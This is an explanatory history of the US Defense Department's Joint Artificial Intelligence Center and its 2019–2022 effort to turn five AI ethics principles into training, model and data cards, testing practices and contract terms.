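# Responsible AI at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2019 to 2022

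## The five principles and the hiring of Alka Patel

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the US Defense Department's central office for artificial intelligence from 2018 until 2022, when the department merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Its main job was to supply the armed forces with AI tools. From early 2020 it also had to turn the department's five AI Ethical Principles, which fill less than a page, into practices that engineers, buyers and commanders would follow. The department came to call this work Responsible AI. Most public accounts of it come from the JAIC and its officials, so it is much easier to find out what they announced than what changed as a result.

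### A wide remit and little authority

In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders from business, universities and nonprofits that advises the Pentagon's leaders, recommended a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the JAIC's founding memo on 27 June 2018. He wanted the center to speed up the delivery of AI across the department and coordinate its scattered projects.

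Much of the urgency came from rivalry with other powers. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (a different Shanahan) became the JAIC's director around the start of 2019. That March, he told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese and Russian investments in military AI "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages" (Shanahan, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). In the 2019 defence authorisation act, Congress had also called for a joint effort to move AI into operational use.

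The JAIC's powers were modest by comparison. It reported to the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and the armed services had to coordinate with it only on AI projects worth more than $15 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). Even on those projects, Shanahan told the senators, the JAIC would not control how a service ran the work or spent its money. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied the JAIC at its request, found in December 2019 that it "does not have directive or budget authorities". Megan Lamberth, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, quoted that finding in *AI Ethical Principles* (2020), a commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. The JAIC could set an example in its own projects, but it had to persuade the rest of the department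 to follow.

Ethics was on the JAIC's agenda from the start, largely because of Google. The company had been working on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify objects in drone footage with algorithms. Jack Shanahan ran Maven before moving to the JAIC. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use* reports that more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work in May 2018, and that Google decided not to renew its contract. Patrick Shanahan nonetheless made Maven the JAIC's first initiative. In the opening paragraph of his memo, he also called for "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety", which Breaking Defense attributed to the Google dispute.

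### From the Board's proposal to the adopted text

The department had no AI-specific principles at that point. In 2018, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board to draft some, according to Klare's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (2020). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Board.

The Defense Innovation Board's study took 15 months. The Board held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables with arms control activists, human rights lawyers and retired four-star generals. It also tested its draft in a classified red-team session and in a tabletop exercise built on realistic policy scenarios. More than 100 experts contributed, and members of the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. The Board's *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, proposed five principles and made twelve recommendations for carrying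 them out. In several of its recommendations, the Board asked the JAIC to sort the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, to assess whether the principles were being properly implemented, and to hold a yearly conference on AI safety.

Mark Esper, by then the defense secretary, adopted a revised version of the principles on 21 February 2020, according to a later memo, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021). The department announced them publicly on 24 February, which many accounts give as the adoption date. Its press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, identified the JAIC as the "focal point" for coordinating implementation. The principles cover both combat and non-combat uses.

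One of the JAIC's first projects was software to forecast when the Army's H-60 helicopters would need maintenance. It offers a simple example of what each principle would mean to a project team.

1. Responsible. Department personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", and will do so "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". If the software passes a gearbox as sound and the gearbox then fails, people in the chain that built, approved and used the tool have to answer for it. They cannot blame the software.

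2. Equitable. The department promises "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". Deasy explained this in terms of data: a team has to know where its data came from and how others used it before, he said in Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). A model that learned mostly from special operations helicopters might misjudge the rest of the fleet, so the team would have to check. With a tool that identifies faces, the same kind of skew could mean that it mistakes members of one group for someone else more often than members of another.

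3. Traceable. The department will build and field AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, the way developers built it and the methods for operating it. The means include "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". A maintenance chief should know roughly what the forecast rests on and when it tends to go wrong, and an auditor should be able to find out which repair records went into it.

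4. Reliable. AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses". The department will test and assure their "safety, security, and effectiveness" within those uses, and will keep doing so "across their entire life-cycles". A team could not move the H-60 model to another aircraft on the strength of the old tests. It would also have to go on testing after the software entered service, since fleets age and flying patterns change.

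5. Governable. The department will design and build its AI capabilities "to fulfill their intended functions". They must also have "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", as well as "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". If the software began grounding healthy helicopters by the dozen, there would have to be a way to notice, shut it off and go back to ordinary inspections.

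Shanahan attributed most of the differences from the Board's draft to lawyers and said the final text kept its "spirit and intent", according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. That is mostly fair, but a few of the changes have consequences, especially the one to the Governable principle. The Board had called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", a compromise on whether to insist that a human be able to switch a system off. The department deleted "human or automated", so the adopted sentence doesn't mention a human, and an automatic cut-out would satisfy it. Some commentators still described human control as part of the policy. The Washington Times (2020) said a human monitor could override the AI at all times, and Klare wrote that human operators must have the ability to shut a system down.

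The Board had wanted the Responsible principle to keep people answerable for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use. The department also cut "outcomes", arguably the word an accident investigator would want most. Other edits made the text broader. Traceable originally required understanding only from "technical experts", and Shanahan could fairly say that "relevant personnel" includes more people. The department weakened "avoid" to "minimize" in Equitable, but it also dropped a phrase that had limited the principle to bias that harmed people.

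### The charge of vagueness

At the briefing on 24 February, a reporter told Shanahan and Deasy that the principles were "awfully vague" and asked when soldiers, officials and contractors would learn what they must and must not do. Deasy replied that Esper's signature had been the first step and that the department was only at "Step 2", explaining the principles to people. Breaking Defense's *DoD Adopts AI Ethics Principles* reports the exchange.

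Others were harsher. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", as the Associated Press reported in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. She pointed to the word "appropriate", which people can interpret in many ways. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) found gaps in nearly all of the principles. It objected that they required uses to be well defined but prohibited none, that they promised steps against bias without specifying any, and that Governable sounded like little more than an off switch. The lack of prohibitions was deliberate, since the Defense Innovation Board had written that it did not design its principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

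"They're broad principles for a reason," Shanahan said. Technology changes, and the last thing he wanted was to "put handcuffs on the department"; detailed guidance would come later. Lamberth, writing for RSIS that October, gave what seems a better reason. The same five principles had to fit logistics, maintenance, command and control, and combat, including systems already in service. A rule precise enough to govern a targeting system would make little sense for a helicopter maintenance forecast.

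This justifies broad language at the top as long as there are narrower rules underneath, and in February 2020 there were none. Nextgov reported that officials told reporters the department would not field any capability that failed to meet the principles, but conceded at the same briefing that they still had to work out "who is held responsible" between software development and fielding. Until such questions were settled, it is hard to see how a system could have failed to meet the principles. Shanahan also spoke of "non-obligatory language in contracts" with companies and said he was not suggesting enforcement at the start.

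The critics were right that the text alone did not bind anyone, and Shanahan's defence amounted to a promise of future guidance. He admitted that this was a large task, calling the Board's 15 months of work "in some ways" the easy part. In May 2020 Klare judged that when and how this would happen remained "largely unknown". Lamberth thought the JAIC would need more authority and resources before the principles could have much effect.

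### "An ethicist"

The promise to hire someone for this work predates the principles. On 30 August 2019, after protests by Google and Microsoft employees, Shanahan told reporters that the JAIC would hire a person with "a deep background in ethics" to work alongside the department's lawyers. He said one of the positions to fill was for "someone who's not just looking at technical standards, but who is an ethicist". He added that he could not have imagined making such a hire two years earlier, according to Nextgov's *The Pentagon is looking for an AI ethicist*.

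He denied that Google's exit from Maven had anything to do with it. He said ethical questions had not come up every day in Maven because humans still looked at what the software detected and no weapons were involved. Six months later, at the February briefing, he sounded less sure. He told reporters that if the principles had existed when Maven began, and the department had been open about its aims, "maybe we would have a different outcome". But he also insisted that the department would have written the principles "regardless of the angst in the tech industry". The protests probably played some part.

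In The Christian Science Monitor's *AI joins battlefield, Pentagon seeks ethicist* (2019), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, asked what the new ethicist would be able to do. He asked, for example, what would happen if the department badly wanted a facial recognition system and the ethicist said no. He also asked whether the ethicist would be an insider with a job to protect or an outsider on a fixed term.

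The job went to Alka Patel, a lawyer, who joined the JAIC's policy staff in January 2020. Shanahan mentioned the hire at the February briefing but would not name her. Reporters learned her name within days. Defense One's *Pentagon Taps Leader to Implement New AI Ethics* reported that she would also lead a new department-wide subcommittee on the subject.

Patel had trained as a materials engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, then earned a law degree and an MBA at Duquesne University. A speaker biography from the Thrival Festival covers most of her career. She spent nine years in private practice as a registered patent attorney, protecting the technology of start-ups, universities and large companies. She then joined the bank BNY Mellon, where she rose to managing director and senior counsel, negotiating commercial contracts and handling privacy and risk. She spent five years there, according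 to *Patel Works To Foster Innovative Business Solutions* (Gerson, 2018). She next became deputy director of Carnegie Mellon University's Risk and Regulatory Services Innovation Center, an $11 million venture with the accounting firm PwC. She ran the center day to day and matched business problems with researchers who could work on them.

Her listed work specifically on AI ethics was a research internship at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which she had begun only in July 2019. None of these biographies includes training in moral philosophy. Her background was not what most people would expect of an "ethicist", but it was sensible for a job that would largely involve contracts, documentation and risk.

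Patel's title changed during her time at the JAIC. In February 2020 the JAIC would not disclose her title or exact duties, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. An undated speaker note, GovExec's *Alka Patel, Head of Ethics AI Policy, JAIC*, lists her as the JAIC's first Head of AI Ethics Policy, and the JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021* still used that title. By May 2021 she was "chief of responsible AI," according to Brown's *How Responsible Artificial Intelligence Is Shaping the Future* (2021). MeriTalk described her as "Responsible AI Lead" when she left that October. "Ethics" had dropped out of her title, and the department had likewise adopted "Responsible AI" as its name for the whole effort.

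The JAIC never quite said that Patel was the promised ethicist. When Defense One published the question, Lieutenant Commander Arlo Abrahamson, the JAIC's spokesman, answered that Shanahan's "intent was to hire a team" when he promised an ethicist. Abrahamson said the policy staff were AI experts with "an ethicist background along with policy experience", and that this "was always the intent".

That does not fit what Shanahan had said in August, when he described one position for one person. It also does not fit his account in February, when MeriTalk quoted him as having kept his commitment "to hire someone to lead our work on implementation of AI ethics principles". He was still describing one person, but no longer an ethicist. Abrahamson did not say whether anyone else on the team held the title. Most likely, the JAIC looked for an ethicist, decided that a lawyer who could manage implementation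 would be more useful, and changed the description afterwards.

Lindsey Sheppard, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, made a good case for a team, better than the JAIC's own. She told Defense One that the work required technical judgment, ethics, law and operational experience, and that seeking all of that in one person who could also get things done in the Pentagon was "looking for a unicorn". She was pleased with the hiring but considered it only the first step. The second was a team "empowered to guide and influence AI development and deployment", and she was waiting to see whether the new hires would have that influence or be "effectively sidelined within the bureaucracy".

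Her question was similar to Lin's, which the officials had not answered. In the remarks reporters published that February, neither Shanahan nor Abrahamson mentioned any power for Patel to stop a project. Any influence she had would have to come through training, advice and the wording of other people's documents. Sheppard also thought the team would learn little at a desk in Washington and should spend time with units in the field, and she hoped it had a good travel budget.

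## Training staff and adding ethics checks to projects

Patel began with a course for a group of "Responsible AI Champions", which the JAIC announced in spring 2020. They would learn the five principles, then return to their usual jobs and advise colleagues on applying them. This approach suited the JAIC because it could not give orders to the armed services, and because Patel and a small policy team could not follow every project themselves.

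### The Responsible AI Champions

The course started in late April 2020, while the JAIC's staff were teleworking because of the pandemic. All 15 participants worked at the JAIC, although FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles* had described a group from across the Defense Department. Patel told MeriTalk that the participants came from areas such as human resources, acquisition, planning and budgeting, and the JAIC's missions. One of them was Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's head of testing and evaluation.

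There was a case for including advisers on AI ethics from human resources and budgeting. The Reliable principle, for instance, requires testing throughout a system's life, which will not happen unless someone has set aside money for it.

The JAIC listed the pilot's goals in a blog post. The first two were to teach participants why AI differs from other technologies and why ethics matters to it, and to give them a baseline understanding of the five principles. The JAIC also wanted participants to learn from one another and form a community that could raise questions and help build Responsible AI into the organisation.

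The course lasted nine weeks, with weekly meetings after some initial training. When the JAIC announced the course's completion in July, it described the teachers only as a "multidisciplinary group of subject matter experts". They used presentations, case studies and small-group discussions. MeriTalk's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to Train AI Champions* had listed product design, testing and acquisition among the areas the training would cover. Patel said she had deliberately made it "an experiential learning process for the cohort rather than a lecture series". She wanted participants to think about how the principles applied to their own jobs, so a contracting officer would presumably consider what to ask of a supplier, and an engineer what to test.

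The Champions then returned to their teams, where they were to teach colleagues, look for new places to apply the principles and act as the organisation's "eyes and ears on the ground", including by escalating concerns. FedScoop noted that Microsoft had piloted a similar scheme.

The JAIC did not say in its announcements who would receive an escalated concern or what that person would have to do about it. A Champion could report a project they thought was unsafe, as could any other employee. In January 2021, half a year after the course ended, Patel still described "governance structures for escalation and decisioning" as something the department had to look at.

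The JAIC declared the pilot a success at once, citing "proven initial success" and "very positive feedback from the cohort members" in its July notice, without figures. Nand Mulchandani, the acting director since Shanahan's departure, called it "an inflection point for the JAIC and DoD AI adoption". It was far too early to say that. Good feedback in the week a course finishes shows only that people liked it. To find out whether the course worked, the JAIC would have had to ask some months later which concerns the Champions had raised and whether any project had changed because of them. The JAIC's January 2021 review of its ethics work gives the number of participants but no examples of such concerns or changes.

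### Taking the course beyond the JAIC

The JAIC meant the first cohort from the start as a trial run for the whole department. By late summer Patel was discussing a larger programme with the armed services and other parts of the department, according to FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*. Shortly before he retired from the military, Shanahan described training the department on AI as "a journey of five to 10 years".

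The first people trained also had little written guidance to teach from. FedScoop reported that the JAIC expected to give employees a detailed guide to the principles within six months. In January 2021, the JAIC was still "working towards" one. The deputy secretary of defense did not sign the RAI Pathway, the strategy that grew out of this effort, until June 2022.

The JAIC had more success adding ethics to courses it was already planning. In 2020 it prepared the department's AI Education Strategy, which sorts the workforce into "archetypes", or broad types of job, and sets out what each needs to learn about AI. According to the Department of Defense fact sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* (2022), the strategy includes a Responsible AI component for every archetype, with the amount and depth varying by job. In October 2020 the JAIC taught some of this material in a pilot course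 for acquisition staff and managers of AI products. The fact sheet also mentions courses for data scientists and for generals, admirals and senior civilian executives.

Unlike the Champions programme, this approach could reach people who would never have joined an ethics programme, including those who write requirements and sign contracts. But ethics was only one part of a general AI course, and the people who took it were not given the job of advising others. Neither the fact sheet nor the JAIC's review includes the number of people who attended or the hours they spent on ethics.

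Patel also planned a second Champions pilot, this time for the whole department, in spring 2021. As she explained in Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021), the aims would be much the same as before, but champions in different parts of the department would now form a network, help one another, and report back on what future policy should cover. Lamberth expected "institutional and bureaucratic resistance" to the JAIC's plans and thought some of it might come from unfamiliarity with AI. If she was right, training was a sensible remedy, but it is unclear whether Patel had the staff for it. Pinelis had said in August 2020 that the JAIC was trying to expand its ethics team, but Patel would not tell Nextgov whether the team would grow.

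It is not clear whether the second pilot ever ran. A U.S. Department of Defense memo of May 2021 strengthened the case for it by making "workforce education and training on RAI" one of the department's aims. But the September 2022 fact sheet, which lists "exemplary efforts" in training, covers the courses for particular jobs and omits the Champions. *References*, a list of documents from the JAIC's successor, the CDAO, has entries as late as May 2023, but its only item on the Champions is an overview of the pilot dated October 2020, months before the second one was due to begin. The most likely explanation is that the courses for particular jobs replaced the second pilot. It could also have gone ahead without publicity, since the fact sheet is short and may have left it out. Neither document reports any results from a department-wide programme.

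### A model card for Project Salus

The JAIC's clearest attempt to turn training into changes in project work was a model card. This is a short document that accompanies a trained model and records what it is for, how its developers built and tested it, and where it is likely to fail. Researchers at Google had proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues, 2018). Harvard Kennedy School's *AI Model Cards* lists the JAIC among the institutions that took notice of it.

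The JAIC created its own card in 2020 and tried it out on Project Salus, an effort begun that March to predict shortages of essential goods during the COVID-19 pandemic. Technology companies and some of the country's largest retailers took part, and the goods included water, food, medicines and medical supplies, according to Roll Call's *Tech, retailers join Pentagon’s AI unit to help with COVID-19 logistics* (2020). The users were the National Guard, whose units had gone into shops to count bottles of water in earlier disasters, and Northern Command, the military command that supports civilian authorities within the United States.

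Salus replaced the counting with forecasts on a dashboard. The Register (2020) reported that the algorithms used stock levels and consumer behaviour to predict food supplies three, seven, 14 and 30 days ahead. The JAIC's spokesman told FedScoop that the team had gone "from concept to fielded prototype in just two weeks" (*JAIC’s new Project Salus links up supply-chain data in fight against coronavirus*). A legal review was still under way then, and officials expected to assess the prototype's performance thoroughly before using it more widely.

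The JAIC's review gives the card's purpose, "traceability and documentation of a trained model", but not its contents, so the table below is an illustration, not the real card. It uses the nine sections of the original format, which *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists in full. The middle column contains facts from press reports and officials' statements, and the right-hand column suggests what the team would have had to add.

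| Section | What published accounts supply | What the team would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | A JAIC prototype from spring 2020, with partners in industry, government and universities | Version, type of algorithm, a contact for questions |
| Intended use | Forecasting shortages for Northern Command and the National Guard | Uses to rule out, such as forecasting demand for aircraft parts |
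| Factors | Nothing specific | Conditions that could affect accuracy: city or countryside, large chain or small shop, normal buying or panic buying |
| Metrics | Forecasts from three to 30 days ahead | Share of real shortages caught, number of false alarms, the level of risk that triggers a warning |
| Evaluation data | Nothing specific | The weeks and places that the team kept aside for testing |
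| Training data | Retailers' data and government data sets | Dates, gaps, and the regions and shops missing from the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Nothing specific | Test results for each factor, and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | A legal review in April 2020 | Sensitive data, effects on human life, possible harms, steps to reduce them, uses that would be especially risky |
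| Caveats and recommendations | A plan to assess the prototype before wider use | Known weaknesses, and when to stop relying on a forecast |

The entries on factors and quantitative analyses matter most for the Equitable principle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model catches 900 of 1,000 shortages in a test. If 800 of the shortages were in cities and the model caught 760 of those, it caught 95% of the urban shortages but only 70% of the rural ones (140 of 200). The overall rate of 90% doesn't show this gap, because most of the shortages were urban. A system that relied on data from large retailers could easily have this problem, since it might have little information about places where people buy from small independent shops. A commander who saw only the 90% figure might send supplies to the wrong counties.

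The entry on intended use would matter more over time. Mulchandani told Government Executive (2020) that he hoped Salus would become the supply and logistics platform for all the armed services, saying, "You just plug in different datasets." The JAIC also confirmed that Salus was a prototype for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a very large programme to link the military's weapons, vehicles and people digitally. New data might be enough for a general dashboard, but not for the predictions, because a model trained on how shoppers empty supermarket shelves can't predict how an army uses fuel. Under the Reliable principle, the model would need new tests, and the next team could use the card to see what the earlier tests had covered.

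One card would probably not have been enough, either. In GovCIO Media's *JAIC is Using Data to Predict Supply Chain Shortages Caused by COVID-19*, Nathaniel Bastian, who was in charge of data science at the JAIC, said Salus had "multiple predictive models". Some of the work also went beyond forecasting shortages. *Mapped Medicare Data Helps US Military Deliver Pandemic Support*, from the mapping software company Esri, describes a map of COVID-19 risk that a company called Humetrix made as part of the Salus team. Health data raises different questions from stock levels, starting with privacy. Esri reported that hospitalisation rates later validated the map. That is encouraging, but Esri was promoting this kind of work, and the result doesn't cover the shortage forecasts.

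The JAIC did not say whether the card led anyone to change a model or limit its use. In September 2020, officials discussing the lessons of Salus with reporters talked about speed, cost savings, teamwork and the need to build tools that help commanders directly. C4ISRNET's report does not mention the card. The test case showed that the JAIC could produce a model card, but the harder test was whether people would consult one before making a decision.

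### Data cards and planned checkpoints

Data cards, roughly the equivalent of model cards for data sets, record where the data came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. Patel had been dealing with these questions before the JAIC adopted the format. At a panel that the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2020) summarised in December, she said her colleagues tried to capture the origin of incoming data, how representative it was and what its limitations were. She gave the example of vendors who label their data differently. A model trained on the combined data may perform badly later, and without a record people may not think to check the labels.

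She also said that staff would pass a data set up for review if it was not supposed to focus on personal information but turned out to have some scattered through it. The JAIC discussed such matters in its Data Governance Council, which brought together engineers, policy staff and the people who would use the products. The council also had to consider the work of keeping good records. The more data the JAIC took in, the more it had to clean, archive and keep ready for audit, so it was sometimes better to leave data where it was.

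In September 2021 the JAIC's *Enabling AI with Data Cards* announced that the center had "recently adopted" data cards and had begun to work out a process for using them. Its definition is slightly muddled, because it says the cards describe data sets but also give an overview of "an existing model's uses and limitations", which is what a model card does. JAIC data scientists were training standard models on publicly available data, measuring their performance, and generating cards as structured files that they could publish as web pages. Producing cards automatically is a good idea, because busy engineers tend to neglect paperwork. But more than a year after Salus, the JAIC was still practising on public data, although in January it had aimed to make model cards part of the normal workflow "for all projects".

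The CDAO later offered templates for data cards and model cards in its Responsible AI Toolkit, along with a table showing which staff should fill in each field of the data card. CDAO's *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* credits them to a 2022 technical report by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government.

The January 2021 review also described two more ambitious tools that the JAIC was developing, a harms analysis and a risk assessment, which teams could use at any stage of a project. The JAIC did not publish the method in the review, but a harms analysis normally identifies who could get hurt, how, how badly, and what would make that less likely. For Salus, those at risk would include residents of a town that ran short of supplies because the model missed the shortage, and patients whose health data leaked.

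The JAIC also wanted to build these tools, with "corresponding checkpoints", into the Joint Common Foundation, its shared cloud platform for developing AI. Patel's team was working on this with the platform's main contractor. The reasoning was that developers would be more likely to use ethics tools if they were part of software they already used. This was probably the JAIC's best idea for getting around its lack of authority, because it could set the defaults on its own platform without having to give anyone orders.

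The effect of a checkpoint would depend on its design. It could stop a team from releasing a model until the team had completed a harms analysis and someone had approved it, or it could be a reminder that a developer closes with one click. The review does not specify which kind the JAIC had in mind, and it describes the effort as "finding ways" to add checkpoints. Even a strict checkpoint would not affect teams that built their AI elsewhere.

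### Turning principles into tests

Testing was the most promising place for a firm check, since a system can fail a test. But ethical requirements are "very qualitative", Pinelis said in Nextgov's *JAIC to expand ethics team*, so her staff had to translate them into something "very objective, very quantifiable for each product". She called the approach "devsecethops", after DevSecOps, the practice of building security into software from the start. The JAIC would collect ethical requirements at the start, along with user and security requirements, and keep sending test results back to the developers.

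A new algorithm would first go through developmental testing. The JAIC had bought a couple of test harnesses, which are programs that run a model through a set of tests and report the results. A vendor could submit a model, see how it did, fix it and try again. Once the algorithm was good enough, the JAIC would test whether it worked with existing systems, how people and the software worked together, and how the full system performed in operation.

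The invented Salus figures illustrate what the translation involves. "Minimize unintended bias" might become a rule that the share of shortages the model catches in the countryside must be within ten percentage points of the share it catches in cities. The Salus model has a gap of 25 points, so it fails. A test harness could check the rule on every new version. But someone still has to choose ten points over five or 20, which is a judgment about how much worse a service rural people should have to accept. Putting a number on the requirement at least lets a commander or a lawyer see that judgment and object to it.

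Some principles are easier to test than others. For the Governable principle, testers could feed the system bad data and time how long its operators take to notice and shut it off. The Responsible principle is much harder to test, because no test harness can measure whether people use good judgment.

Pinelis told FedScoop that her staff had "tried to build ethics into every piece of the test and evaluation process". She added that few of the JAIC's programs were mature enough to go through all the types of testing. Most were still at an early stage, so in the summer of 2020 the full process existed mainly as a design. Testing was also slow. Mulchandani complained that people were doing much AI testing by hand and that there were "not enough tools and products" for it. Pinelis hoped for software that could warn users when a model was unsuited to a particular input. Patel said that even with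 better tools, people would make the final decision whether to go ahead.

The JAIC was under pressure to move quickly. Patel said ethics was "not meant to be an obstacle or slow things down", but acknowledged that it might seem that way if rival countries put fewer limits on their own military AI. Pinelis was firmer. According to Nextgov, she thought the department was unlikely to use AI for much more than making tedious processes more efficient "until we've figured out how we can quantify and test" adherence to the principles. Within a month, the JAIC's leaders were describing Salus as preparation for their new work on AI for warfighting. They could build such tools without breaking Pinelis's condition, as long as they did not field them. But mistakes in these new projects could be far more serious than failing to spot a shortage of bottled water, and few of the JAIC's existing projects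 had been through the full set of tests.

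## Writing the principles into contracts

The five principles govern the Defense Department's own conduct. A company that builds AI for the department has to follow them only if its contract requires it. Companies supplied much of the technology the JAIC worked with, so from spring 2020 the JAIC tried to write the principles into its contracts.

### Where a principle can enter a purchase

In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides a purchase into three phases. An agency first sets its requirements and issues a request for proposals (RFP) or similar document, then compares the bids and picks a winner, and finally oversees the winner's work. The agency can apply a principle in any of these phases. Suppose the department is buying a model to forecast shortages, as in Project Salus, and worries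 that the model will miss shortages in rural areas.

| Where the principle enters | Invented example | Known use by the JAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement in the RFP | Every bidder must explain how it will make the model work in rural areas | Joint Warfighting RFP (2020), data-preparation RFP (2021) |
| Criterion for judging bids | The explanation counts for 10 of the 100 points that decide the winner | None announced |
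| Contract term | The winner must report urban and rural results every month and retrain the model if they drift apart | A task planned for every data-preparation order; possibly the Joint Warfighting order |
| Acceptance test | The department pays only if the gap is ten percentage points or less in a test that it runs itself | None announced |

The blanks in the last column matter because a company has little reason to spend money on a requirement that earns no points, and without a test the department has to take the company's word that it has done the work.

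### The Joint Warfighting task order

The JAIC started with its Joint Warfighting initiative, which was to supply AI for military operations. In spring 2020 it issued a request for proposals (RFP) for the initiative and cited the five principles in the statement of work, FedScoop reported. A statement of work describes what the contractor must do and normally becomes part of the contract. On 18 May, less than three months after the department announced the principles, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton won the resulting five-year, $800 million task order. The JAIC made the award together with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency.

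GSA (2020) said the work would help embed "AI decision-making and analysis at all tiers of DoD operations". MilitaryLeak (2020) reported that the tasks ranged from labelling data to building AI products and moving them into systems already in the field. Booz Allen Hamilton (2020) described its role as "prime systems integrator", which meant working with other companies, so any ethics terms would have had to apply to them too.

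Mulchandani, then the JAIC's chief technology officer, said the following week that this was one of the department's first attempts to put its ethics policies into an RFP. MeriTalk reported that there had been a "huge internal debate" about how to apply the principles in code. Mulchandani contrasted the stakes with those at Netflix, where the worst a poor recommendation can cause is "a bad movie night".

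The JAIC did not release the RFP and declined to show FedScoop its guidance to contractors, so outsiders cannot check what it wrote. The statement of work may have required a record of data sources for every model, which would have let the JAIC reject work that came without one. Or it may have named the principles only as background, requiring nothing specific of Booz Allen. Shanahan had suggested in February that contract wording would not be obligatory, but Abrahamson told FedScoop that the policy team would give guidance on "areas that we expect vendors to comply". It is also unclear whether ethics counted in the choice among the six bids listed by HigherGov, a database of federal contracts.

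Some of this secrecy was normal, because an RFP for a task order usually goes only to companies that already hold the parent contract. It is harder to see why general advice on ethics had to stay private.

The government's option to extend the order gave the JAIC strong leverage over Booz Allen. The base period ended in May 2021, and the government could then extend the order to as late as May 2025. If Booz Allen had neglected the principles, the government could have let the order lapse without proving a breach of contract. The JAIC never said publicly that ethics would affect the decision.

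### Outside advice and new powers from Congress

By January 2021 the JAIC had begun to change its purchasing processes more generally, according to Nextgov. It sought advice at a workshop with the World Economic Forum. In June 2020 the World Economic Forum (2020) had published "Procurement in a Box", a toolkit that advises governments on assessing risks and on drafting and evaluating proposals. The workshop placed no duties on vendors, and the JAIC did not announce that it had adopted any part of the toolkit.

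Congress then gave the JAIC more power to buy AI itself. The defence authorisation act for 2021, which became law on 1 January, allowed the director to buy up to $75 million of it a year, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). Lamberth told Nextgov that the JAIC's leaders had wanted this for some time and that it would make them faster and more flexible. It should also have given them more say over the wording of their contracts. But the Booz Allen order averaged $160 million a year, more than twice the limit, so the largest purchases would still have to go through other agencies.

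Section 235 of the act covers the "acquisition of ethically and responsibly developed artificial intelligence technology". Patel named it as one of the provisions that could support her work. Despite its title, it imposed no duty on vendors. The text, which appears in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), gave the defense secretary 180 days to assess whether the department had the ability, resources and expertise to ensure that the AI it bought met this description. The assessment had to cover several practical questions:

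- whether staff in the relevant jobs knew enough about ethics, law and technology to advise on purchases
- whether the department's processes encouraged or required buyers to consult them
- whether the department should retain outside experts to fill any gaps

The secretary then had 30 days to brief the defence committees in Congress. Congress wanted to know whether the department was able to check that its AI was ethically developed, but did not require it to check any particular product. Inside Global Tech overstated the requirement when it summarised the section as calling for a report on whether the department's AI was ethically developed. The law also required only a briefing, so the department could comply without publishing its answers.

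### Buying tests and data

In February 2021 the JAIC issued a request for proposals for companies to test and evaluate AI, with a ceiling of more than $249 million. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* mentions no ethics terms, but the purchase could still have helped, because an acceptance test needs someone competent to run it. The JAIC planned to sign blanket purchase agreements, which settle prices and conditions in advance for later orders, so that offices across the department could hire testers without starting from scratch.

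The data-preparation RFP that followed that spring had much clearer ethics terms. Under Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Development (DRAID), companies would collect, clean, label and manage data for any part of the department. Every order would include a task requiring contractors "to demonstrate how their products and solutions address or instantiate" the principles, "and/or aid in mitigating ethical risks", according to JAIC's *Enabling AI Data Readiness in the Department of Defense*. Other tasks covered technology for finding bias in data and checks for groups missing from the data. Breaking Defense's *JAIC Seeks Commercial Partners For AI Data Prep* linked the emphasis on ethics to the Pentagon's efforts to regain the private sector's trust after Project Maven.

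This is the best evidence that the JAIC meant to bind vendors. Once the task was in an order, a contractor would have to provide the demonstration just as it had to provide the labelled data. The arrangement also suited an office with little authority, because the task would come with every DRAID order, including those from offices that had never thought about AI ethics. Those offices could still buy their data services elsewhere, however.

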